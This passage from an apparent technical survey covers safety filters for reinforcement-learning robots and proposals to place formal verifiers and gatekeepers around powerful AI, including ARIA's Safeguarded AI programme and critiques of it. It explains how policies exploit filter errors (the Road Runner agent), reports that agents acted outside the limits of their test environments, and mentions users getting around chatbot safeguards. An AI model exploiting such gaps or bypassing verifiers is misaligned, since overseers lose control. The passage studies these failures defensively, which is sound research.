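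The proof also leaves out wear on the machine, unless the designers include it in the reward. In the drone simulations, raising the weight of the correction penalty from 0.1 to 10 lowered the measure of how fast the commands changed from 9.4 to 3.8, while the return with the filter on hardly changed. The motors received much gentler commands, but a designer who looked only at return would miss the difference. Raising the weight to 100 lowered the measure only to 3.0 and reduced the return by about 4 per cent.

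Whether to penalize a policy during training for triggering the filter depends on how much the designers trust the filter to be present and exact. If it is both, training without the penalty is simpler and avoids the excess caution that a heavy penalty can cause. If the filter might fail or be switched off, or if interventions are undesirable in themselves, it is worth giving up some reward for a policy that rarely triggers the filter.

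### Nearly perfect filters

Real filters come close to perfection at best, and the two kinds of error have very different effects on the theorem. Consider first a filter that only raises false alarms. Suppose that in every state, the best action it allows is worth at most $\delta$ less than the best safe action, counting later rewards under optimal safe behaviour. The loss can recur at every step, but discounting limits the total to

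$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a loss of 0.01 per decision adds up to at most 1. A slightly overcautious filter therefore reduces reward by only a limited amount, and this loss shrinks to zero as the filter improves. This fits the car tests, where a valid but imperfect filter did not visibly reduce performance.

Missed detections have no comparable limit. A filter that lets one unsafe action through still defines a fixed environment, so the convergence part of the theorem still applies, and the agent ends up with the best result the filter allows. This makes strong optimization harmless behind an exact filter but dangerous when the filter misses unsafe actions. In the last row of the table, the best result is 9, so an algorithm that reliably finds the optimum will find it. The rarity of the error affects only how long the search takes. The Road Runner agent behaved similarly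 when it discovered a kind of death that its Blocker missed.

The same applies to harms that the designers left out of $\mathcal F$. If the failure set contains collisions but not, say, driving through a puddle next to a pedestrian, a perfect filter always allows that, and the optimal policy does it whenever it saves time.

Oh and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealized filter, and offer the value-based tests as evidence that an approximate one can still reduce violations. *FAITH*, which builds on their work, applies the theorem to an exact filter and notes that the guarantee does not extend to the learned filter the robots actually use. *Turning Safety into Competence*, which also builds on it, lists guarantees under imperfect filters as an open question.

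## Robots trained against learned filters

Nobody can calculate a perfect filter for a walking robot, so researchers train an approximate one. In several studies from 2026, a task policy then learned to maximize reward with such a filter in place. Most of these policies were much safer than unfiltered ones, and none of the main systems collapsed as the Road Runner agent's Blocker did. Whether another learned filter would work as well depends on its training data and on whether its errors would earn the policy any reward.

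### A frozen filter and a new policy

*FAITH* uses three networks for safety. The first is a critic that estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Designers define harm as a number that is positive inside the forbidden region. For a point that must stay between −1 and 1 on a line, it is the distance from zero minus 1. The critic learns from the equation

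$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\Bigl\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Bigr\},$$

where $h(s)$ is the harm in the current state and $s'$ is the next state. The worst harm from now on is either the present harm or the worst harm still to come, whichever is larger. The second network is a fallback controller that learns to choose the action with the least predicted harm.

The third network is the filter. It receives the state and the proposed action $a$, and it learns to output an action $u$ that minimizes

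$$\lVert u-a\rVert^2+\lambda\max\{0,\ Q_h(s,u)+\delta\}.$$

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalizes predicted harm, with a margin $\delta$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of safety relative to staying close to the proposal.

PPO trains the task policy on the task reward alone. Normally all the networks train together, so the filter keeps changing as new data arrives. To test whether this matters, the researchers froze a finished filter and trained PPO behind it. They used the point on the line, whose reward is highest beyond its limits, and a car-circling task like the one Oh and colleagues used.

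| Version | Line: return | Line: safe runs | Circle: return | Circle: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy trained together | −220.64 | 100% | 19.20 | 100% |
| Finished filter frozen | −221.09 | 99.98% | 18.46 | 100% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% | 8.96 | 98.44% |
| No data from the fallback controller | −221.63 | 83.87% | 18.17 | 97.66% |
| A quarter of the usual weight $\lambda$ | −208.23 | 0.01% | 18.98 | 95.31% |

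The frozen filter worked almost as well as the changing one. On the circling task, the average return over three seeds was 18.46 ± 1.39 with the frozen filter and 19.20 ± 0.71 with the changing one, so the difference may be due to chance. Policies that had not trained through the filter got lower returns and broke the limits more often. Adapting to the filter therefore made these policies safer, although it could have taught them to get past it.

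The researchers counted violations from the simulator's true state, not the critic's estimates, so a violation that the filter missed would still count. The number of runs limits how rare a failure they could detect. On the line, a violation was already unavoidable from 350 of the 4,096 starting states, which leaves 3,746. A policy with no violations in 3,746 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.08 per cent.

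The way the researchers chose which policies to test could also hide a late, sudden failure like the Road Runner agent's. They saved copies after 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000 training iterations and tested only the safest. If, after iteration 1,900, a policy had found an error it could exploit, they would have tested an earlier copy.

The researchers also trained the full system on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to follow walking commands without entering a protected area. It stayed out in all but two of 4,096 runs, compared with 80 per cent of runs for the unfiltered policy, and kept 97 per cent of that policy's return. In a harder test that added a push to each run, the robot stayed out in 85 per cent of runs with the filter and 22 per cent without it. In some of these runs the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. The researchers did not repeat the frozen-filter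 test on the humanoid. The deployed controller has no formal guarantee, because the critic discounts future harm, $\lambda$ is finite, and all the networks make errors.

### When the filter is too weak

The same study includes a filter with a much larger error. It is designed as if the controller could change the point's speed instantly, and it limits that speed to a multiple $\alpha$ of the distance to the boundary. In reality the point brakes like the simplified car, so its highest safe speed at distance 0.5 is 1. At that distance, the filter allows a speed of only 0.25 with $\alpha=0.5$, but 1.5 with $\alpha=3$, which is too fast to stop before the boundary.

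The researchers trained PPO behind both versions. With $\alpha=0.5$, 99.95 per cent of runs were safe and the return was −241.39. With $\alpha=3$, no run was safe and the return was −187.46. The best possible safe policy has a return of −219.37, so the policy trained with $\alpha=3$ gained reward by crossing the limit. The error lay on the direct route to the reward, so the policy did not need to search for a rare flaw.

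The learned filter failed in a similar way when the researchers cut $\lambda$ to a quarter. Almost every run on the line was unsafe, and the average return again exceeded that of the best safe policy. The filter's training formula suggests why. If each unit of correction reduces the predicted harm by $g$, correcting further is worthwhile only until the correction reaches $\lambda g/2$. A filter with a small $\lambda$ can therefore fix a slightly unsafe proposal but not an extreme one. Turning full acceleration into full braking on the line takes a correction of 2, so $\lambda g$ must be at least 4. A policy that maximizes reward needs the largest corrections because it proposes full acceleration towards the limit.

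The change from success to failure was abrupt. At half the usual $\lambda$, 99.99 per cent of runs on the line were still safe. The circling task was less sensitive, with about 95 per cent of runs safe at a quarter of the usual $\lambda$. Designers can find a good setting if they can count violations in a simulator. Without a simulator, they might not notice that the filter is too weak until the policy has learned to overcome it.

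### What data the filter learns from

The frozen filter had already learned from a policy that pursued the same reward, including that policy's unsafe proposals, while the Road Runner Blocker had learned only from a new agent's play. The frozen-filter test therefore shows that a filter trained against one optimizer can work against another with the same goal, but not that a filter would work if it had never encountered such an optimizer. The frozen filter may have succeeded because of what it had learned from that policy's data, even though it was no longer learning.

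However, the policy's own data is not enough to train the filter. During normal training, the system sometimes lets the fallback controller act and stores the results for the filter to learn from. When the researchers replaced these runs with more runs of the filtered task policy, the share of safe runs on the line fell to 83.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 27.92. With three seeds, those figures imply that two policies were almost perfectly safe and the third was safe only about half the time. The researchers suspect that the critic's estimates became unreliable for actions missing from its data. The system also keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments, because a safer policy produces fewer new ones and the filter could otherwise lose its ability to recognize danger.

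In each round of *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, the system learns a model of how the robot moves, trains a filter inside that model, and then freezes the filter while a new policy learns from scratch. The system trains the filter against the previous round's policy, with random noise added, and against purely random actions. The filter also treats any situation where the model is uncertain as a failure. The policy therefore has to stay where the data supports the filter's predictions, and it gets more freedom as the data grows.

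This addresses errors in unusual situations, like the one the Road Runner agent found. In a task where a cart had to carry a balanced pole to the edge of its permitted range, the system failed at most once during training on each of ten seeds. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, it failed at least a hundred times less often than the comparison methods. Failures on the cart task increased when the researchers stopped giving the filter extra practice in states that preceded failures and in states from high-scoring runs.

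The method has two weaknesses as a test of an unrestricted optimizer. The policy loses reward when the filter corrects it, so training favors staying away from the filter's limits. The protection also depends on the model's uncertainty estimate, which is based on disagreement among several networks, and these can all agree on a wrong prediction. On the walker, the return stopped improving, and the researchers suggest that the region of reliable predictions grows too slowly when a robot has many moving parts.

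### A touchdown game

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other end first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. Before training any task policy, the researchers trained the filter's fallback controller and safety critic against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. For each action the task policy proposes, the filter looks for the closest action that the critic accepts, and switches to the fallback controller if it finds none. The task policies then trained against each other and against their own earlier versions. The filter stayed fixed during this training, so it never learned from them, and it stayed on during testing.

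The researchers write that the policies learn to "cooperate with the filter", that is, to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The policies get no penalty for triggering the filter and learn only from what happens after it intervenes. Theorem 1, the paper's version of the perfect-filter theorem for games, supports this approach. A perfect filter lets every safe strategy through unchanged, so a player that could gain by switching to a safe strategy could make the same gain in the filtered game.

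The researchers compared these policies with policies trained by four other methods, which used penalties, cost limits or early termination. They then added the same filter to the other methods' policies after training. They ran both the symmetric game and a version with one attacker and one defender.

| Policies | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: safe games | Attack/defence: games won | Attack/defence: safe games |
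|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Four other methods, no filter | 37–56% | 65–84% | 22–68% | 47–70% |
| The same four, filter added later | 41–54% | 84–92% | 31–50% | 69–77% |

The filter is approximate, since policies trained behind it still had a safety violation in one in ten symmetric games. Some of these may have been collisions that the opponent caused. If the policies had learned to exploit the filter's errors, they should have had more violations than policies filtered only after training. They had about as many in the symmetric game and about half as many in the other version.

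Training was also long. The researchers ran 8,192 copies of the game for 5,000 iterations, or about 41 million steps even if each copy took only one step per iteration. The Road Runner agent found the error it exploited after about 16 million frames. But a robot that breaks a safety rule loses the game, so it rarely gains from slipping past the filter. The policies therefore had a reason to avoid the filter's errors during training, unlike the Road Runner agent, which was rewarded for repeating them.

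A harder test would use a filter that had never learned from the policy and whose errors earn the policy reward. The crude speed filter on the line meets both conditions, and it failed on every run at $\alpha=3$. Its error was large and easy to reach, so these runs are weak evidence of how long a policy would take to find a rare error.

The researchers also measured exploitability, which is how much a policy can lose to an opponent that targets its weaknesses. They played each policy against the other trained policies and recorded the best result any opponent achieved, as wins minus losses divided by games played. This best result averaged 0.11 against the policies trained behind the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the others. The opponents included unfiltered policies that took more risks, but none had trained specifically to beat a finished policy, so a dedicated opponent might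 do better than 0.11.

Finally, a real robot played ten rounds in each role against a person. It completed its task in seven rounds in each role, and stayed safe in eight rounds as attacker and nine as defender. The strongest competing method did only one or two rounds worse on each measure, so there were too few trials to rank the two methods. But the trials do show that the policy and its filter could work together against an opponent that neither had been trained against.

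### When an old error keeps its value

If a shield learns at the same time as the policy, its early errors can affect the policy long after the shield has corrected them. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes how this happens. An immature shield lets an unsafe but rewarding action through, and the policy learns that the action is valuable. The shield later improves and blocks the action. If the agent updates its value estimates only for executed actions, the estimate for the blocked action no longer changes, and the policy keeps proposing it.

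Their remedy changes the update rule for the task policy's values:

$$(\mathbf B_{\text{safe}}Q)(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb E\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr] & \text{if } a \text{ is safe enough in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the unsafe action has a learned value of 10 and the best safe action has a value of 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each rejection lowers the unsafe action's estimated value by 10%. After seven rejections it is about 4.8, and the agent switches to the safe action. Rewards must not be negative, or a safe action could have a lower value than a blocked one.

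Goodall and Belardinelli contrast the new rule with Recovery RL, an earlier method that records the proposed action as if the system had executed it. They argue that recording it this way does not resolve the problem. In a simple table of values, though, Recovery RL would also lower the old estimate, to whatever the replacement action earns. The new rule helps a policy recover from errors that the shield has corrected, but neither method helps with an unsafe action that the shield allows, because that action keeps its full value.

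Goodall and Belardinelli also deal with the problem that a shield with a fixed risk threshold lets a policy take the same risk again and again. Their shield accepts an action at step $t$ only if the chance of ever breaking the safety rule, with the fallback in control from then on, is below $\epsilon_t$. The thresholds for all steps add up to at most a total $\epsilon$. One suitable choice is

$$\epsilon_t=\frac{6\epsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2}.$$

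With a total risk limit of 5 per cent, this allows a risk of about 3 per cent at the first step, 0.8 per cent at the second and 0.03 per cent at the tenth. If the fallback is safe enough from the start and the shield calculates the risks correctly, the total risk stays within the limit for any task policy.

The requirement that a shield calculate risks correctly is hard to meet when the shield has to learn them. For a model-based version, the proof gives the number of times the agent must try every action in every state. In a small world with 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10 steps, the agent must try each action in each state on the order of 100 million times to reach an accuracy of 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The convergence proof for the learning versions requires infinitely many tries, but a working shield prevents this for the most dangerous actions.

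Most of the experiments use small grid worlds and similar problems. In one comparison, where the shield knew the exact probabilities, the agent was safe in 99.7 per cent of episodes in a small version of Pac-Man (target 99 per cent) and 95.1 per cent on a media-streaming task (target 96 per cent). The shortfall on the streaming task was within the margin of error. The versions that learned the risks also met their targets in most environments, and missed mainly in the larger ones. A deep-learning version played the Atari game Seaquest with higher returns than the comparison methods and few violations, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough.

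### Safety on average

A weaker approach limits the average cost of unsafe behaviour. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget, which is the expected cost it may still incur. A learned critic estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest known action until the expected cost is within the budget.

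Suppose the remaining budget is 0.1, the policy proposes an action with an expected cost of 0.5, and the safest action has an expected cost of zero. The shield then substitutes the safest action 80 per cent of the time and allows the risky one the other 20 per cent, whereas an ordinary safety filter would always block an action it had identified as dangerous. Like any cap on expected cost, a budget of 1 also permits a catastrophe with a cost of 100 in one run out of 100, if the other 99 runs have no cost.

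The guarantee also depends on the critic's accuracy. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues prove that at every stage of training, the expected cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $x_0$ is the initial budget, $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, and $\Delta_b$ is the critic's largest error in any state and for any action. With $\gamma_c=0.99$ and a largest error of 0.1, the expected cost may exceed the budget by 20.

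The bound uses the largest error, so it holds no matter which errors the policy finds. A low average error on test data offers no such protection. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues cite conditions under which the largest error shrinks to zero, for instance when the critic keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. For a neural network controlling a robot, designers can test only a small fraction of all states and actions, so they rarely know how large the largest error is.

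## Proposals that place a verifier around an unrestricted AI system

Nobody could measure the largest error of the robots' learned filters, so the evidence for their safety was statistical. Some researchers instead want proofs of safety for AI systems far more general than a robot's controller. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss failures that others find later. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

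### Model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe system adds three components to the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. It might require, for example, that the chance of injuring anyone stay below one in a million. The verifier produces evidence that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. This evidence can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time increases.

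Together, the three components act as a safety filter, with the AI as the task policy. The simplified car's filter has all three: equations for braking, a rule against hitting the wall, and a check that $v^2\le 2d$. A verifier can check each output during operation, as a filter does, or check the whole AI once before deployment, and Dalrymple and colleagues include both approaches.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and considers only the top three levels strong enough. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. At level 8, the verifier measures how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, and at level 10, people can also read and check the proof.

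Proofs suit an untrusted AI because they are much harder to find than to check. People can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. An AI that nobody understands can then search for a proof, and the checker will reject the proof if it is invalid.

### The gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to build such a system. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, calls the safeguard a gatekeeper. The plan had these steps:

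1. Experts and AI models write the world model and the specification together, and people audit the result.
2. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a policy for one task.
3. Other AI models search for a proof that the policy keeps the risk below the agreed limit, and a simple program checks the proof.
4. During operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model to find situations that the model did not anticipate.
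5. A backup policy, which performs worse but is safe in more situations, takes over when verification of the main policy fails.

This is close to the Simplex architecture, with the backup policy as the fallback controller. The programme aimed to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple wanted domains that scientists already understand and that are not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions.

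### How free the AI system is

The general framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues allows an unrestricted optimizer. They write that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the core AI system, which can remain uninterpretable. Every filter's guarantee rests on the same reasoning, since it does not depend on the task policy.

The ARIA plan was more restrictive. It called for special-purpose policies with guarantees over a limited period, and for networks that are easy to verify. It also suggested training the policy with the verifier in place, so that the policy chooses only among actions the verifier would accept. These measures limit what the policy can do and for how long, but not how hard it maximizes reward. Unlike quantilization, neither proposal relies on weakening the optimizer's selection of actions.

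| Design | AI system | Limits on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI, general framework | Any | The verifier must approve its outputs; designers can also limit how long it runs |
| Gatekeeper in the 2024 ARIA plan | Powerful model adapted to one task | One domain, a fixed period, a verifiable network |
| AI that searches for proofs | Model trained on mathematics and computer science | It interacts only with a theorem prover |

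The last row is Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for building the verifier. They reason that an agent trained only to extend a library of proofs would learn little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power. In this proposal, both the limits on the AI itself and the check on its output contribute to safety.

### Who supplies the world model

Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to supply much of the model for an economy or a household. One method is to have language models write the world model as a program that experts can read. Another is to learn many candidate models from data and weight each by its probability, so that the verifier can account for disagreement among them.

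People are especially hard to predict. The proposed solution is to have the model list possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and to require that the system be safe for all of them. For example, to keep a household robot from bumping into a person, the model can allow for a step in any direction at up to 2 metres per second instead of predicting where the person will walk.

Such a conservative model replaces missed detections with false alarms. This works for the robot, which can slow down when someone is near. It works less well for an AI that gives advice, because people could react harmfully to almost any sentence. If the model allowed for every reaction, the verifier could not approve anything.

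### What bounds the model's error

A proof about a model says something about the world only if the model's error has a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the policy is safe in the model for $n$ steps. In reality, the policy is then safe with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

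With $\epsilon=0.001$, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. To guarantee 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ must be about one in a million.

The bound also has to hold whatever the policy does. An error rate measured on past data does not ensure this, as the failure of the Road Runner Blocker showed. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work in which the error of such simplifications was measurable. A measured error supports the guarantee only if it also holds in the situations the policy will seek out.

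Runtime monitoring provides a second defence. If observations contradict the model, the system can hand control to the backup before the error causes harm. But some errors show up in the data only after the harm has happened. The monitor also cannot detect model errors about parts of the world it does not observe, and a policy could learn to exploit those errors.

### What counts as a safe fallback

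A fallback has to bring the system to a state where it can safely remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. They propose a fallback with its own, smaller specification and a model that makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The weaker assumptions are essential because the fallback takes over when the main model may be wrong.

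The safe fallback is less clear for an AI acting in the open world than for a car, which can park. An AI that manages an electricity grid cannot safely stop unless someone else takes over balancing supply and demand. Switching off an AI does not withdraw instructions it has already sent to hundreds of people. Software is an easier case because if the verifier rejects a program the AI wrote, nobody runs it and the existing system continues as before.

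Designers can also have the verifier approve an AI for a limited period, after which the AI shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it is reapproved. This makes each proof easier, but the specification must cover harm that appears after the period ends. The risks of successive periods add up, as they do for a shield that accepts a small risk at every step.

### Which harms the specification misses

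Many machines already have formal safety specifications, such as a limit on the probability of a collision. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalize, because whether advice is harmful depends on the listener and on disputed judgements about harm. Designers may use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may track harm in normal use but stop doing so when a strong optimizer pursues it, so the specification may have to be very accurate.

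They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A limit on the probability of injury can be fully met, whereas an instruction to make people as healthy as possible always leaves room for improvement. They intend this requirement to reduce optimization pressure, and it does so for the specification itself. But a policy that also maximizes a task reward still has an incentive to use all the risk the specification permits.

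Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for unrelated accidents. However, it would permit an AI grid controller to let a blackout happen that a human operator would have prevented.

Narrow specifications are easier to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted location. A proof about listed pathogens does not cover a new one, but everyone can see which pathogens are on the list. The proof also holds only if the physical machine matches the model used in it. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so some proposals extend the proofs to chips and sensors.

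### Actions that bypass the verifier

A verifier can check only the actions that pass through it. A car's task policy can act only through the throttle and brakes, but a general AI on a networked computer may find ways to act that bypass the verifier. The proposals therefore also need containment, meaning barriers that prevent the AI from doing so.

In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had acted outside the limits of their test environments. These reports are evidence that containment can be imperfect, which makes it harder to assume that every action of a capable agent will reach the verifier. They do not show that an agent defeated a verified filter, because a test environment restricts what an agent can reach but does not require a proof that each action is safe.

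### The dispute over physical guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that the code was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Eliminating software faults would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

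Biology is Dickson's main example of a system too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years. The simulation would also need detailed starting data, and when scientists at Google mapped just a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection and adds that an approach that gives up generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

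A comment published with Dickson's essay argues that the essay attacks a broader proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make, because checking whether a machine is making a known pathogen does not require simulating a human body. This is a good answer for the narrow applications, but it does not help with Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious example, an AI that bounds the risk of harm from any given genetic sequence.

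The definition of guaranteed-safe AI also allows a non-zero probability of failure. Dickson accepts that rough estimates of failure rates would be a more reasonable goal, but finds them much less useful when even a 1 per cent chance of producing a pathogen is too high. Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them already are. However, regulators base the bounds for drugs mainly on trials, and a trial cannot account for a policy that searches for the trial's weaknesses.

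Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. But an attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might propose. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to audit.

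### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA no longer plans to build the gatekeeper as first designed. In late 2025, it cancelled an £18 million competition to choose an organization to develop the machine-learning part. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

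The hope in the original plan was that developers would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems placed behind it, so ARIA turned to making society more resilient to AI in general.

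The £59 million programme, due to end in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of physical applications, although existing projects continue. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that address problems including containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Ammann still lists physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a verified backup as a later application.

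Software comes closer to meeting the conditions for an exact filter, because it is easier to model than a body or an economy and rejecting a program is usually a safe fallback. Dalrymple also notes that a proof is much harder to game than a set of tests, because the code has to be correct in every case. An AI can therefore search for code and proofs without restriction if the checker is sound and the specification covers what matters.

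Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A program can satisfy an incomplete specification and still leak data through a channel the specification omits. The current call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding programme therefore requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they expect. A separate team will try to break each verified system.
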